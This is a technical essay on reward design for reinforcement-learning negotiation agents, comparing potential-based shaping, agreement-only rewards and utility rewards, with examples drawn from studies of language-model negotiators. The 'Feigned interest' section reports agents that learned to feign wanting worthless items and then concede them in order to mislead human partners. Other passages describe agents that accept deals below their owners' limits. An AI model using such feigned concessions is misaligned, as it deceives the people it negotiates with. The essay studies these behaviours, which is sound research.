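Suppose the designer of the three-round negotiation sets the potential to a rough guess at the chance of a deal: 0.2 at the start, 0.5 after the first move and 0.8 after the second.

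| Move | Extra reward | Reward including the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second | 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Third | 0.9 × 0 − 0.8 = −0.80 | 0.20 |

The discounted return is 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.22 + 0.81 × 0.20 = 0.61, exactly 0.2 less than the original 0.81. But the opening move now brings an immediate reward, so its Q-learning estimate rises to 0.125 in the first negotiation instead of staying at zero until the third. If the buyer stalls for a round and the potential stays at 0.5, the buyer loses 0.05.

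Müller and Kudenko emphasise that the potential must be zero wherever an episode can end, including when training cuts it off after a fixed number of steps. So in a negotiation, a deal, a break-off and a missed deadline all need a potential of zero. Suppose a deal is worth 0.3 to a buyer and no deal is worth 0.4. If the designer gives the deal a potential of 0.2, then without discounting the buyer gets 0.5 for agreeing and learns to accept the worse outcome.

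In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) describes the original guarantee as applying to a potential that stays fixed throughout training. According to Müller and Kudenko, it also holds for potentials that change during learning. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends it to potentials that depend on the whole history of states. A designer could therefore assign a higher potential when a seller has been conceding steadily than when a seller has stopped conceding, even if the latest offer is the same.

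The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy. With that potential, the average reward is exactly zero for every optimal move and lower for every other move, so the agent can recognise a good move immediately. But a designer who knew those values wouldn't need to train the agent. Even an ideal potential may not help if the learner's initial estimates are poorly chosen. In a grid-world test by Müller and Kudenko, a learner with this potential learned quickly when its estimates started at 0, but hadn't settled on a good policy after 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1.

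Potential-based shaping also doesn't help GRPO when each negotiation has a single advantage. All eight negotiations in a group start from the same state, so without discounting, shaping subtracts the same Φ(s₀) from each total reward. The group mean falls by the same amount, which leaves the advantages unchanged. A group in which every negotiation fails still has advantages of zero. A learner can benefit from this kind of shaping only if it credits each move separately.

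### Whether to reward individual turns

Tabacof and Joglekar chose not to reward individual turns. They argue that scoring each turn requires either a judge or a rule about conceding. Both build in assumptions about good strategy, which the agent is supposed to learn. Bagga and colleagues' rule, for example, gives the buyer higher rewards for lower offers before there is any evidence about which offers work. A reward for narrowing the gap between two offers would similarly encourage a seller to concede when it might do better by holding out.

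The shaping theorem partly answers this objection, because a potential based on the gap can't make conceding the best policy if it wasn't already. But the theorem is about the best policy, which an agent may not reach in the time available. Tabacof and Joglekar's longest training runs have 104 updates, each based on 128 negotiations. After so little training, a seller's behaviour could still depend heavily on the designer's choice of potential.

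The main argument for extra rewards is that without them a learner may never reach its first deal. Suppose an untrained agent succeeds once in 1,000 negotiations. A batch of 128 would contain at least one deal only 12% of the time, and more than 99% of groups of eight would contain no deal. A Q-learner whose estimates all start at 0, and which receives 0 for no deal, wouldn't change those estimates until it succeeded. A negative reward for failure would steer it away from moves it had already tried, but wouldn't indicate which of the others leads to a deal.

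Tabacof and Joglekar didn't face this problem, because before training even their weakest seller closed most of its deals. Learning was much less successful in the larger games of *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data*, where ten players receive their payoffs only at the end. The table shows how much the players' total payoff changed compared with not negotiating.

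| Method | Change in total payoff | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Choose deals by their immediate payoff | +7.60 | 5.71 |
| Explore without rewards, then plan | −44.65 | 26.56 |
| PPO, a policy-gradient method | −46.00 | 26.38 |

The benchmark paper suggests that general-purpose learning methods perform poorly when rewards are this sparse. But the comparison favours the first method, which had the payoffs of every possible state, while the two learners had only completed games and their final rewards. The standard errors are also large, and the table includes no learner with extra rewards. The results are consistent with the argument for helping the learner, but they don't show that late rewards caused the failures.

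Tabacof and Joglekar acknowledge that rewarding individual turns might change the results for their smaller models. A warm start avoids the need for such rewards, but a similar objection applies because the agent begins by copying someone else's strategy. Bergemann and colleagues also penalize the agent for moving too far from the copied policy, which preserves some of that strategy after the rewards begin.

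## Why rewarding agreement alone makes an agent seek any deal

A learner that assigns credit well gets better at whatever its reward measures. Pittl and colleagues infer from the 2017 cloud broker's reward that its decisions "should lead to an agreement", but they don't spell out the reasoning. The inference needs four assumptions, which together support the stronger conclusion that the broker will also make agreements its owner would be better off without.

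1. The reward has one value for any agreement and a lower value for no deal.
2. The agent receives no other rewards, and the designer applies no discounting.
3. Training moves the policy towards a higher expected return.
4. The more the agent concedes, the more likely the opponent is to accept.

If all four conditions hold, the agent concedes as far as its actions allow, or at least until further concessions stop making a deal more likely.

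### From the reward to the concession

Let A be the reward for an agreement, B the reward for no deal, and p the probability that a policy leads to an agreement. The expected return is

E[G] = pA + (1 − p)B = B + p(A − B)

The policy can change only p in the formula, and the return rises with p because A is greater than B. The best policy is therefore the same for any values of A and B, as long as A is greater. The table applies two pairs of rewards to the buyer with a budget of 100 and one offer left.

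| Offer | Probability of a deal | Expected return with rewards of 1 and 0 | Expected return with rewards of 10 and −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.50 |
| 75 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 4.00 |
| 95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 9.25 |
| 110 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10.00 |

With either pair, the buyer learns to offer 110, which is 10 over its budget. If the designer bars offers above the budget, it learns to offer 95. Cutting the reward for agreement from 1 to 0.1 wouldn't make the buyer choosier, as long as failing to agree still earned less. In group-relative training, the values matter even less, because the advantages for 10 and −5 are nearly identical to those for 1 and 0.

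When the buyer raises its offer from 95 to 110, it pays 15 more on every purchase and gains a deal with one more seller in twenty. It would make the same choice if the higher offer were 1,000. If every seller accepts 110, an offer of 150 earns the same return, so the reward doesn't determine which of the two the buyer settles on.

An agent rewarded only for reaching agreement faces what planning researchers call a MAXPROB problem. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, a 2012 paper on Markov decision processes in which an agent tries to reach a goal state, defines this as the problem of maximising the probability of reaching the goal while ignoring the cost of actions. Here the goal is an agreement, and the ignored cost is the price. A dead end is a state from which the agent can't reach the goal, such as a negotiation the seller has already left.

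### Discounting and haste

Without discounting, the agent has no reason to concede early. Suppose the buyer has two turns instead of one and can't offer more than 100, and each seller still accepts any price that covers its cost. The buyer could offer 95 immediately, or offer 60 first and raise it to 95 if the seller refuses. Both plans reach a deal with 95% of sellers, so they earn the same reward. But under the second plan the buyer pays an average of 84 per purchase instead of 95, because 30% of sellers accept the 60.

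With a discount factor of 0.9, the slower plan is worth less:

0.30 + 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.885

Offering 95 at once is still worth 0.95, so the buyer now learns to offer 95 to everyone, including sellers who would have accepted 60. The risk that a seller will leave has the same effect. If one in ten of the sellers who refuse 60 leaves before the second offer, the slower plan reaches a deal only 88.5% of the time.

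Discounting also makes the two reward values matter. Suppose an agreement earns 0 and no deal earns −1. An agreement is worth 0 on any turn, so the agent gains nothing by settling early. A failure is worth −0.81 on the third turn but only about −0.39 on the tenth, so an agent that expects to fail does better by prolonging the talks.

Instructions, like rewards, can make language-model agents finish negotiating sooner. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between a buyer and a seller over a quantity and a payment. The prompts normally included discount factors that reduced the value of later deals, and the agents bargained for longer when this information was removed. Liang and Xu didn't train the agents, so the result shows how they responded to the prompt, not what they would learn from a discounted reward. Tabacof and Joglekar discourage delay more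 directly during training by subtracting a small penalty when a seller drags out a negotiation.

### When nearly every negotiation already succeeds

The assumption that training raises the return is weakest when little return is left to gain. Raising the offer from 60 to 95 increases the buyer's chance of a deal by 0.65, while raising it from 95 to 110 adds only 0.05. If the buyer chooses between two offers equally often, the average policy-gradient push towards the higher offer is proportional to this increase, so the push from 95 to 110 is 13 times weaker than the push from 60 to 95. The buyer would also need about 76 attempts with each offer before the expected difference between 95 and 110 reached two standard errors, compared with about three for 60 and 95.

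Training may therefore end before the buyer reaches 110. In group-relative training, the signal also disappears from any group in which every negotiation succeeds. The terms of the deals then depend mostly on how the agent negotiated before training.

For a language model, the starting policy may already favour agreement over good terms. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Qwen3 model, not yet trained to negotiate, with a budget of 56 for a beauty product listed at 70. The model opened at 50 and, when the seller asked for 60, went straight to 56, treating its limit as a target. In tests on 128 products, the same model proposed prices above its budget in about 10% of negotiations.

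*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, a 2026 study of small language models, found a similar pattern. An untrained buyer with a target of $209 for an item listed at $275 opened at $209 and accepted $275. After the model was trained to imitate examples, it conceded too much in 29.4% of cases, more often than before. Rewarding agreement alone would not have given either model a reason to stop conceding.

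Starting policies with similar deal rates can also differ greatly in the quality of their deals. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, a 2026 study of negotiations among several language-model agents, GPT-5.4-Mini reached agreement in 99.5% of baseline runs without its reasoning mode and in 95.5% with it. But 67.8% of the agreements reached without reasoning were invalid, meaning that an agent had accepted less than its walk-away value, compared with 14.7% of those reached with it. An agreement-only reward would score the version without reasoning slightly higher. These agents were following prompts and hadn't trained on such a reward, so their poor deals also show that deal-seeking can have other causes.

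Even a good starting policy can learn to seek any deal. If a tough negotiator closes 98% of its deals, it can earn more reward only in the remaining 2%, and conceding is often the easiest way to close those. With enough training, it could give up good terms in the other 98% to close the remaining 2%.

### Conceding and closing in the 2026 tournament

The assumption that concessions make acceptance more likely seems safest for a final offer, since a seller who would take 80 should also take 90. It generally holds with people, too. *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, a 2023 study of negotiation between people and agents, describes an agent that learned to make no concessions because its simulated training partner accepted very unfavourable deals. Human partners, however, often preferred to walk away with nothing.

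Over several turns, however, the opponent also learns from each concession. A buyer who jumps from 60 to 90 may lead the seller to expect 110, and the talks may fail if the buyer's limit is 100. If the buyer instead moves from 60 to 65 to 68, the seller may conclude that little more is available.

Evidence on how concessions affect deals comes from a tournament that Bergemann and colleagues ran among five language models from 2025. Each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, and each of the 25 pairings negotiated over the same 600 listings, making 15,000 negotiations. The buyer's limit was at least as high as the seller's in 400 listings, and no price suited both sides in the other 200. The seller posted an opening price, and the two had up to ten rounds to agree.

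The results below cover the 400 listings where a good deal was possible. A model's concession rate is the share of the gap between its current offer and its limit that it gave up each round. For example, a buyer with a limit of 100 who raises an offer from 60 to 80 has a rate of 0.50.

| Buyer | Concession rate | Deal rate | Surplus share |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.47 | 98.0% | 47.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.51 | 96.7% | 44.9% |
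| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.52 | 94.4% | 35.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.53 | 94.0% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.67 | 86.4% | 24.3% |

The faster a buyer conceded, the fewer deals it made and the smaller its share of the surplus, without exception. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest and did worst on both measures.

| Seller | Concession rate | Deal rate | Surplus share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.43 | 91.7% | 72.6% |
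| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.50 | 92.1% | 49.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.52 | 95.2% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.54 | 94.9% | 57.6% |
| o3 | 0.55 | 95.6% | 77.0% |

Sellers that conceded faster mostly made more deals, consistent with the argument's assumption. The most successful seller, o3, opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It could therefore concede much more and still finish with a high price.

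Bergemann and colleagues argue that a buyer who concedes quickly reveals how much it is willing to pay. That could explain Flash's poor terms, but it is a less convincing explanation for its lost deals. They also link Flash's low deal rate to walking away more often, which could explain the lost deals even if Flash also conceded quickly. But its results against individual sellers don't clearly support this explanation. A buyer that walks away easily should lose the most deals to sellers who open high, yet Flash reached agreement in 91.5% of negotiations with o3, whose opening prices were the most aggressive, and in only 83.3% with DeepSeek-V3, whose opening prices were the most modest.

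The concession rate is also an imperfect measure. Bergemann and colleagues calculated it only for valid deals, so it doesn't show how quickly Flash conceded in the negotiations that failed. And because the rate is relative to the remaining room, a buyer with a limit of 100 has a higher rate when it moves from 90 to 95 than when it moves from 50 to 65, although the second concession is three times as large. Finally, the five models differ in many other ways, so a clean test would have one model concede at different speeds to the same opponents.

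Even if fast concessions lose deals, only part of the argument fails, because the first three assumptions still imply that training favours whatever makes agreement most likely. If holding firm closes more deals, the agent learns to hold firm, and its owner gets better terms by luck. In either case, the reward is almost the same for good and poor terms. As sellers, o3 and GPT-4.1 would have earned average agreement rewards of 0.956 and 0.952, although o3's share of the surplus was 19 percentage points higher.

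### Sellers who always accept, never accept or can't agree

The buyer's behaviour also depends on which seller it meets. The table shows the return from a single final offer to each of three sellers, with a reward of 1 for a deal and 0 for no deal.

| Seller | Offer of 60 | Offer of 95 | Offer of 110 | Offer of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts anything | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Never accepts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
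| Has a cost of 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When the seller accepts anything, a buyer rewarded only for agreement has nothing to learn, because every offer earns the same reward. A buyer that starts by offering 60 will probably keep offering 60 rather than become more generous, and one that starts by offering 110 will keep wasting money.

A seller who never accepts and makes no offers of its own also gives the buyer nothing to learn from. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* includes a party like this, which pretends to negotiate but secretly prefers that the talks fail. But if the seller refuses every offer and keeps asking for 150, the buyer can get its reward only by accepting 150. Anyone who knew how the buyer had been rewarded could exploit this by naming the worst terms the buyer is able to accept and waiting.

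If the seller's cost is 120 and the buyer's budget is 100, no deal suits both sides. Without a limit on its offers, the buyer learns to pay 120, which counts as a success. With a limit, every offer earns 0, but the buyer has no incentive to recognise that a deal is impossible and leave, because it earns the same by making offers until the deadline.

Bad deals of this kind occurred in the tournament. In the 200 listings without a zone of possible agreement, any deal broke one side's limit. Bergemann and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, selling to o3, agreed to a price below its cost in 11.5% of these negotiations. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%, while o3 never did so against itself. An agreement-only reward would count all of these losses as successes. In the same paper's training experiments, even a reward based on surplus share pushed models towards closing deals.

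### Tracking agreement and having it as a goal

The derivation predicts what the buyer will do, but it doesn't show that anything inside the buyer represents agreement. A simple learner might store one number for each offer: 0.30, 0.60, 0.95 and 1.00. It picks the offer with the largest number. Suppose sellers become suspicious of offers above 100 and start refusing them. If the numbers no longer change, the buyer will keep offering 110, because that offer was the most likely to be accepted when sellers behaved as they had in training. If the buyer is still learning, its estimate for 110 will fall and it will switch to 95.

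*Discovering Agents*, a 2022 paper on how to identify agents in causal models, builds a test on this difference. Under the test, a system is trying to influence an outcome if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. A rock blocking a stream fails because it would stay in place whatever the effect. The buyer with fixed numbers also fails, but the buyer and its learning process together pass. A language model may pass even after training has ended, since it can respond during a conversation to signs that a seller distrusts large concessions.

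*Measuring Goal-Directedness*, a 2024 paper, objects that this test's result depends on how the researcher draws the causal model, and that it gives only a yes or a no. It proposes a continuous measure based on how well a supposed goal predicts what the system does. For example, the buyer could be described as doing whatever makes a deal most likely, or as always making its highest offer. With ordinary sellers, both descriptions predict an offer of 110, so no number of these negotiations could distinguish them. With suspicious sellers, the first predicts an offer of 95, while the second still predicts 110.

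*Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, a 2025 paper, points out that almost anything with inputs and outputs can be described as pursuing a goal, so the choice of rival description matters. Someone could say that an agent with a fixed acceptance threshold "wants" a deal, but that description is informative only if it predicts something that a simpler one misses.

Behaviour can also mislead us about an agent's goals. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, note that an agent may have a goal but lack the ability to achieve it, or may behave well without having the goal. They had a language model navigate a grid to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference to its performance. In some grids, the model needed a key to open a door. When they removed the door but left the key,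 the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. A negotiating agent might similarly pursue signs of agreement, such as a seller's friendly "deal!", even when no contract follows.

Researchers can also look for a goal inside the model. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) call an internal state a goal only if it forms before the action, allows different means in different settings, and lasts while the action is under way. They studied a model writing short programs with several steps. Before the model began writing a step, they could usually tell which one it would be from the activity of 122 of its attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. When they copied this activity from a Python program into a C++ program, the model usually carried out the same step in C++.

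The same method could distinguish a negotiator whose goal is agreement from one that has only learned to concede. A researcher would train a language model with an agreement-only reward, freeze its weights, and test it with two groups of sellers. The first group would accept higher offers more often, while the second would make clear in conversation that they leave after any large concession. A model with only a habit of conceding would lose deals with the second group. The researcher would then record the model's internal activity just before it concedes to a seller in the first group and copy it into a negotiation with the second. The model should hold firm if that activity represents agreement and raise its offer if it represents conceding.

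The untrained model would have to take the same test. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that their model repeatedly rereads its goal from the task description instead of carrying it forward in memory. If a negotiator's prompt tells it to reach a deal, the goal may come entirely from the prompt, not from the reward.

A designer can contain a habit of conceding by limiting the offers an agent can make. But an agent that pursues agreement might find other ways to get it, such as promising a delivery date that its owner can't meet.

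### When the reward does little harm

An agreement-only reward is reasonable when the owner would be content with any deal the agent can make. A shop with fixed prices that lets an agent negotiate only the delivery day loses little if the agent always gives customers the day they prefer. In Tabacof and Joglekar's environment, any contract beats no deal, so an agreement-only reward could not teach the seller to accept a deal worse than none, but it could teach the seller to sign the worst contract available. How much the seller would lose depends on the difference in value between the best and worst contracts.

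Hard limits can create the same situation by blocking bad deals. Liu and colleagues do this for their simulated seller. Their program intercepts any response that would take the price below the seller's cost, so the buyer can't profit from the seller's mistakes. Liang and Xu recommend an automated profit check for weaker models. In their experiments, the weakest group accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest.

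A limit on offers prevents losses but doesn't secure a gain. With offers above 100 barred, the example buyer pays 95 and keeps 5 of its budget, even when the seller would have accepted 60. If the list included an offer of 100, and a few more sellers accepted it, the buyer would pay 100 and keep nothing. When only agreement is rewarded, the agent tends to pay its reservation value. The owner could lower the limit to 80, but would then lose every deal with a seller whose cost is above 80.

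The reward also suits an owner who earns a fixed fee for each deal. If a broker receives 2 for every contract it arranges, an agent that maximises the deal rate also maximises the broker's income. But the client pays the contract price, so a client with a budget of 100 would lose 10 on a purchase at 110, while the broker would still collect its fee.

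## Rewarding the terms of the deal

The client's loss would count in training under a utility reward, which rises with the value of the agreed terms. For the buyer with a budget of 100 and one offer left, the simplest version is the surplus, which is the budget minus the price, with 0 for no deal. If sellers accept an offer of x with probability p(x), its expected return is

E[G] = p(x) × (100 − x)

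| Offer | Probability of a deal | Surplus if accepted | Expected surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.30 | 40 | 12.00 |
| 75 | 0.60 | 25 | 15.00 |
| 95 | 0.95 | 5 | 4.75 |
| 110 | 1.00 | −10 | −10.00 |

The buyer learns to offer 75 and accepts a 40% risk of no deal. Raising the offer from 60 to 75 brings in another 30% of sellers at a surplus of 25 each, a gain of 7.5, but the buyer pays 15 more to the 30% who would have sold for 60, a loss of 4.5. Raising it again to 95 would bring in another 35% at a surplus of 5 each, a gain of 1.75, but the buyer would pay 20 more to the 60% who would have sold for 75, a loss of 12.

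The best offer now also depends on how much the buyer values the purchase. With a budget of 150, the four expected surpluses are 27, 45, 52.25 and 40, so the buyer offers 95. An agreement-only reward leads to the same offer at either budget. If a seller's cost is 120, a buyer with a budget of 100 would lose 20 by agreeing, so it does better to let the talks fail.

### Ways to score a deal

Researchers usually convert the surplus to a standard scale. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, the seller's reward runs from 0 for a price equal to its cost to 1 for the list price. In *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), which trains language models for multi-turn conversations, an agent divides books, hats and balls with a partner. The agent earns 1 for getting items worth half the total value to it and 2 for getting everything. A fixed scale doesn't change which policy is best, because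 it multiplies all the rewards by the same positive number.

Liu and colleagues use the surplus share as the reward, which is 1 when their buyer pays exactly the seller's cost and 0 when it pays its whole budget. This scale differs between sellers, which can change the buyer's behaviour. Suppose in the example 30% of sellers have a cost of 60, 30% a cost of 75, 35% a cost of 95 and 5% a cost of 110. The expected surplus shares for offers of 60, 75 and 95 are 0.30, 0.49 and 0.45. Offering 95 is almost as good as offering 75 by this measure, although it saves less than a third as much money. This is because capturing the whole gain of 5 from a seller with a cost of 95 gives the same reward as capturing the whole gain of 40 from a seller with a cost of 60. Surplus share keeps expensive items from dominating the training, but an owner who wants to save money should reward the amount saved.

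Utility rewards can reduce a language model's tendency to agree to anything. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* includes a task in which a small model arranges meetings for someone with private preferences about the time. After training, the model scheduled fewer meetings (74%), but the share of outcomes with the highest possible utility rose from 16% to 38%, and the share with no utility fell from 63% to 35%. In a negotiation over a job, the share of agreements that gave the worker their first choice of workplace rose from 39% to around 70%.

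### Agents trained on their own utility

Before much of this research moved to language models, several groups trained smaller agents with utility rewards. In 2009, Yasumura and colleagues rewarded an agent for each deal with its utility minus a reservation value of 3, on a scale from 0 to 5, and gave it −1 for no deal. The agent learned to concede very little when negotiations couldn't fail, but conceded more once failure was possible.

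They then ran 100 negotiations against each of three opponents. One was a "selfish" agent that considered only its own utility when making proposals. The other two used a method called KDE, adapted to make either small or large concessions. The last column below uses the training reward to combine the deal rate and the utility.

| Opponent | Deals in 100 | Learner's utility per deal | Opponent's utility per deal | Learner's average reward |
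|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 99 | 3.42 | 2.88 | 0.41 |
| KDE, small concessions | 13 | 2.76 | 3.80 | −0.90 |
| KDE, large concessions | 57 | 3.71 | 2.36 | −0.03 |

The learner got its best terms from the KDE agent that made large concessions, but the 43 failures cancelled out the benefit. The learner's deals with the other KDE agent were on average worth less than its reservation value.

Bakker and colleagues rewarded their 2019 agent with the agreed utility, or with its reservation value if the talks failed. Trained against a Boulware opponent, which concedes late, it averaged 0.88 across six scenarios, 0.41 more than an agent that made random offers. It had learned to ask for nearly everything and wait. This works well against an opponent that concedes on a schedule, but much less well against one that concedes only when the agent does.

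In one small scenario with strongly conflicting interests, Bakker and colleagues trained a single policy against two tit-for-tat agents and two opponents with schedules. It scored between 0.90 and 0.92 against the opponents with schedules. Against the tit-for-tat agents it scored 0 in three of four settings, because it didn't make the concessions they required. A policy trained only against one of those agents had scored 0.71 and 0.63 in the same scenario, so a deal was possible. Bakker and colleagues report utilities without deal rates, which makes such failures easy to miss in an average.

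Chang (2020), in *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, similarly found that learners exploited agents whose concessions depended on time but cooperated with some that responded to the learners' behaviour. An agent's toughness therefore depends on the opponents it meets in training as well as on its utility reward.

Sengupta and colleagues trained their agent against three simple opponents, in one of the 18 domains they later used for testing. The agent earned 25% more utility than the best of seven agents that had finished in the top three of the annual negotiating competition. Against 47 agents, its average advantage was 37.4%, and 30 of the differences were statistically significant. Sengupta and colleagues don't report deal rates either. They also set every reservation value to zero, so the agent never had to recognise a deal that was worse than no deal.

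Higa, Fujita and colleagues (2023) report both measures in *Reward-Based Negotiating Agent Strategies*. They tested four learning agents against nine opponents, including past competition winners, in seven domains. Three of the learners received a reward equal to the deal's utility, or −1 for no deal. The fourth was a deep-learning version of Bakker and colleagues' agent. The nine opponents also negotiated with one another for comparison.

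| Agent | Deal rate | Average utility over the seven domains |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-gradient learner, separate choice for each issue | 99.9% | 0.81 |
| Deep version of Bakker and colleagues' agent | 99.7% | 0.77 |
| Policy-gradient learner, choice among whole offers | 99.3% | 0.73 |
| The nine opponents | 93.0% | 0.68 |
| Q-learner, choice among whole offers | 84.0% | 0.62 |

The best learner reached more deals than the nine opponents and got more from each deal. If failures count as zero, the learner's utility averaged about 0.81 per completed deal and the opponents' about 0.73. So a utility reward doesn't always lower the deal rate, especially when the agent can learn what a particular opponent will accept. The Q-learner did worst because it often failed to find any agreement in the larger domains.

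The comparison favours the learners, though, because each trained in the same domain and against the same opponent it faced in the test, and Higa and colleagues kept the best of ten training runs. The learners lost utility to Boulware opponents by settling too early. Their discount factor of 0.99 may have contributed, since it makes a deal on the fortieth turn worth about a third less than the same deal on the first.

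Renting and colleagues (2024) removed some of these advantages by testing their agent on randomly generated problems it had never seen. The agent's reward was the utility of the deal, without discounting, and it did well against four simple opponents. When the researchers added agents from the 2022 competition to both training and testing, its performance fell against every opponent, including the simple ones.

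They suggest that the agent couldn't adapt well to so many kinds of opponent. They also point out that the competition agents play a "game of chicken", in which each side holds out until the deadline, hoping the other will give in. To learn this game, an agent has to keep refusing for many turns before it can find out whether a late concession helps.

### What average utility leaves out

In the later dissertation, Renting (2025) concludes that learning agents generally outperform agents that don't learn, but also argues that designing agents for their own utility makes many negotiations fail. In one tournament, even the top agent failed to reach a deal in about 11% of its negotiations. Such failures would be wasteful in an application like energy management, where households that both produce and use power need to cooperate.

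Renting also found that average utility is an unreliable way to rank agents, because the ranking depends on which other agents are in the tournament. Suppose a tough agent earns 0.9 against a soft opponent and 0 against a tough one, while a soft agent earns 0.5 and 0.3. Against nine soft opponents and one tough one, the tough agent averages 0.81 and the soft agent 0.48. Against two soft opponents and eight tough ones, the averages are 0.18 and 0.34, so the soft agent ranks higher. The 37.4% advantage that Sengupta and colleagues measured in a group of 47 agents could therefore be different in another group.

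### Selfish and prosocial rewards

A designer can also change whose interests the reward reflects. In *Prosocial or Selfish?*, Sunder, Vig and colleagues (2018) trained agents to decide which of six clauses to include in a contract. Each agent privately assigned every clause a positive or negative value, and its score was the total value of the included clauses, scaled to a maximum of 1.

A selfish agent's reward is its own score from any agreement. A prosocial agent's reward is also its own score, but only if both sides benefit and no other deal would help one side without hurting the other. For any other agreement, the prosocial agent receives −0.5. Both types receive −0.5 if they reach no deal.

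Two prosocial agents that trained together reached agreement 96.2% of the time and scored 0.65 and 0.66. Two selfish agents that trained together agreed 88.3% of the time and scored 0.54 and 0.69. One of them had learned to compromise, because neither would have earned much if both had held out. When Sunder and colleagues paired selfish agents from different training runs, the deal rate fell to 59.0% and the scores to 0.42 and 0.48.

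They also had 38 people play three games against each agent.

| Agent's reward | Training partner | Deal rate | Agent's score | Human's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Prosocial | 72.3% | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Selfish | Selfish | 73.8% | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Prosocial | Selfish | 92.9% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Prosocial | Prosocial | 87.4% | 0.58 | 0.62 |

The selfish agents outscored people but did barely better than the prosocial agents. The largest difference between any two agents' scores was 0.04, which could be chance with only 114 games each. The people's scores varied much more, from 0.39 to 0.62. In this experiment, the selfish reward mainly hurt the other side and led to fewer deals, with little benefit to the agent's owner.

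Sunder and colleagues rewarded a fifth agent with the sum of both sides' scores. On each turn, it chose which of the other four agents' offers to use. It learned to begin selfishly and become more generous later. It reached agreement with people 88.3% of the time, and the two sides scored almost equally (0.57 and 0.56). But both selfish agents outscored it, 0.66 to 0.54 and 0.71 to 0.55. Renting's dissertation likewise says that a selfish opponent can exploit agents that maximise the total benefit to both sides.

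In the running example, a joint reward does not depend on the price once the parties agree. The buyer's surplus is 100 − x and the seller's is x − c, where c is the seller's cost, so the total is always 100 − c. With the four seller costs assumed earlier, the expected totals for offers of 60, 75, 95 and 110 are 12, 19.5, 21.25 and 20.75. The buyer therefore offers 95 and keeps less than a quarter of the expected total. Unlike a buyer with an agreement-only reward, it does not offer 110, because buying from a seller with a cost of 110 would lose 10 in total.

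### Feigned interest

A utility reward can also encourage misleading tactics. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents to divide books, hats and balls by exchanging messages in English. The items are worth 10 points in total to each side, but the two sides value them differently, and no deal earns 0.

The first agent only imitated human negotiators. The most goal-directed version then trained with a utility reward against a fixed copy of the imitator. Before sending a message, it simulated how the conversation might end and chose the message with the highest expected score.

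| Agent | Partner | Deal rate | Score per deal | Score with failures as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | Imitation agent | 87.9% | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| Reward training and simulation | Imitation agent | 94.4% | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| Imitation only | Human | 76.5% | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| Reward training and simulation | Human | 57.2% | 8.0 | 4.6 |

The goal-directed agent improved on every measure with the partner it had trained against. With people, it got better terms but lost so many deals that its overall score was slightly lower than the imitator's. It often repeated the same demand in different words, which worked better on the simulated partner than on people.

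Lewis and colleagues found many cases in which an agent pretended to want an item that was worthless to it and later gave it up as a concession. In one, the two hats were worth 5 points each to the agent, and the four books and the ball were worth nothing. The agent first offered a person the ball in exchange for everything else, including the books. When the person refused, it gave up the books and asked for only the hats. The person agreed, which gave the agent all 10 of its possible points and the person 6.

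Nobody had programmed this tactic, and the people whose conversations the agent imitated were generally honest. The reward counted only the items each side received, so asking for the books didn't lower the agent's reward, and giving them up made its demand for both hats look like a compromise. Lewis and colleagues don't report how often this happened or how much of it came from the reward training rather than the simulated conversations. An agent rewarded only for reaching agreement would gain nothing by keeping both hats, but it could still learn to make false concessions if they helped close deals.

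### When the utility function is wrong

The main objection to a utility reward is that someone has to know what each deal is worth. Bakker and colleagues acknowledge that a real agent would have to get these utilities from its user. Renting considers it unrealistic to assume a precise value for every possible outcome. Someone arranging a meeting is more likely to say that they're busy on Tuesday morning or prefer earlier times, and may change their mind during the negotiation.

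Wrong weights can make an agent pursue poor terms. The firm renting storage gave price a weight of 0.6 and capacity 0.4. If those weights should have been reversed, the agent could give up too much capacity for a better price.

| Offer | Utility with the stated weights | Utility with the correct weights |
|---|---|---|
| 200 GB at 40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 800 GB at 70 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 GB at 80 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

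The agent earns the same reward for all three deals, so it will favour whichever the provider accepts most readily. If that is 200 gigabytes at 40, the worst of the three, the agent will learn to propose it, and further training will only make the agent better at getting that deal.

Rewarding only agreement avoids having to choose weights, but every deal then earns the same reward, even 200 gigabytes at 100, the worst terms on both issues. Rough weights would usually serve the firm better, unless they were so wrong that they favoured terms it didn't want.

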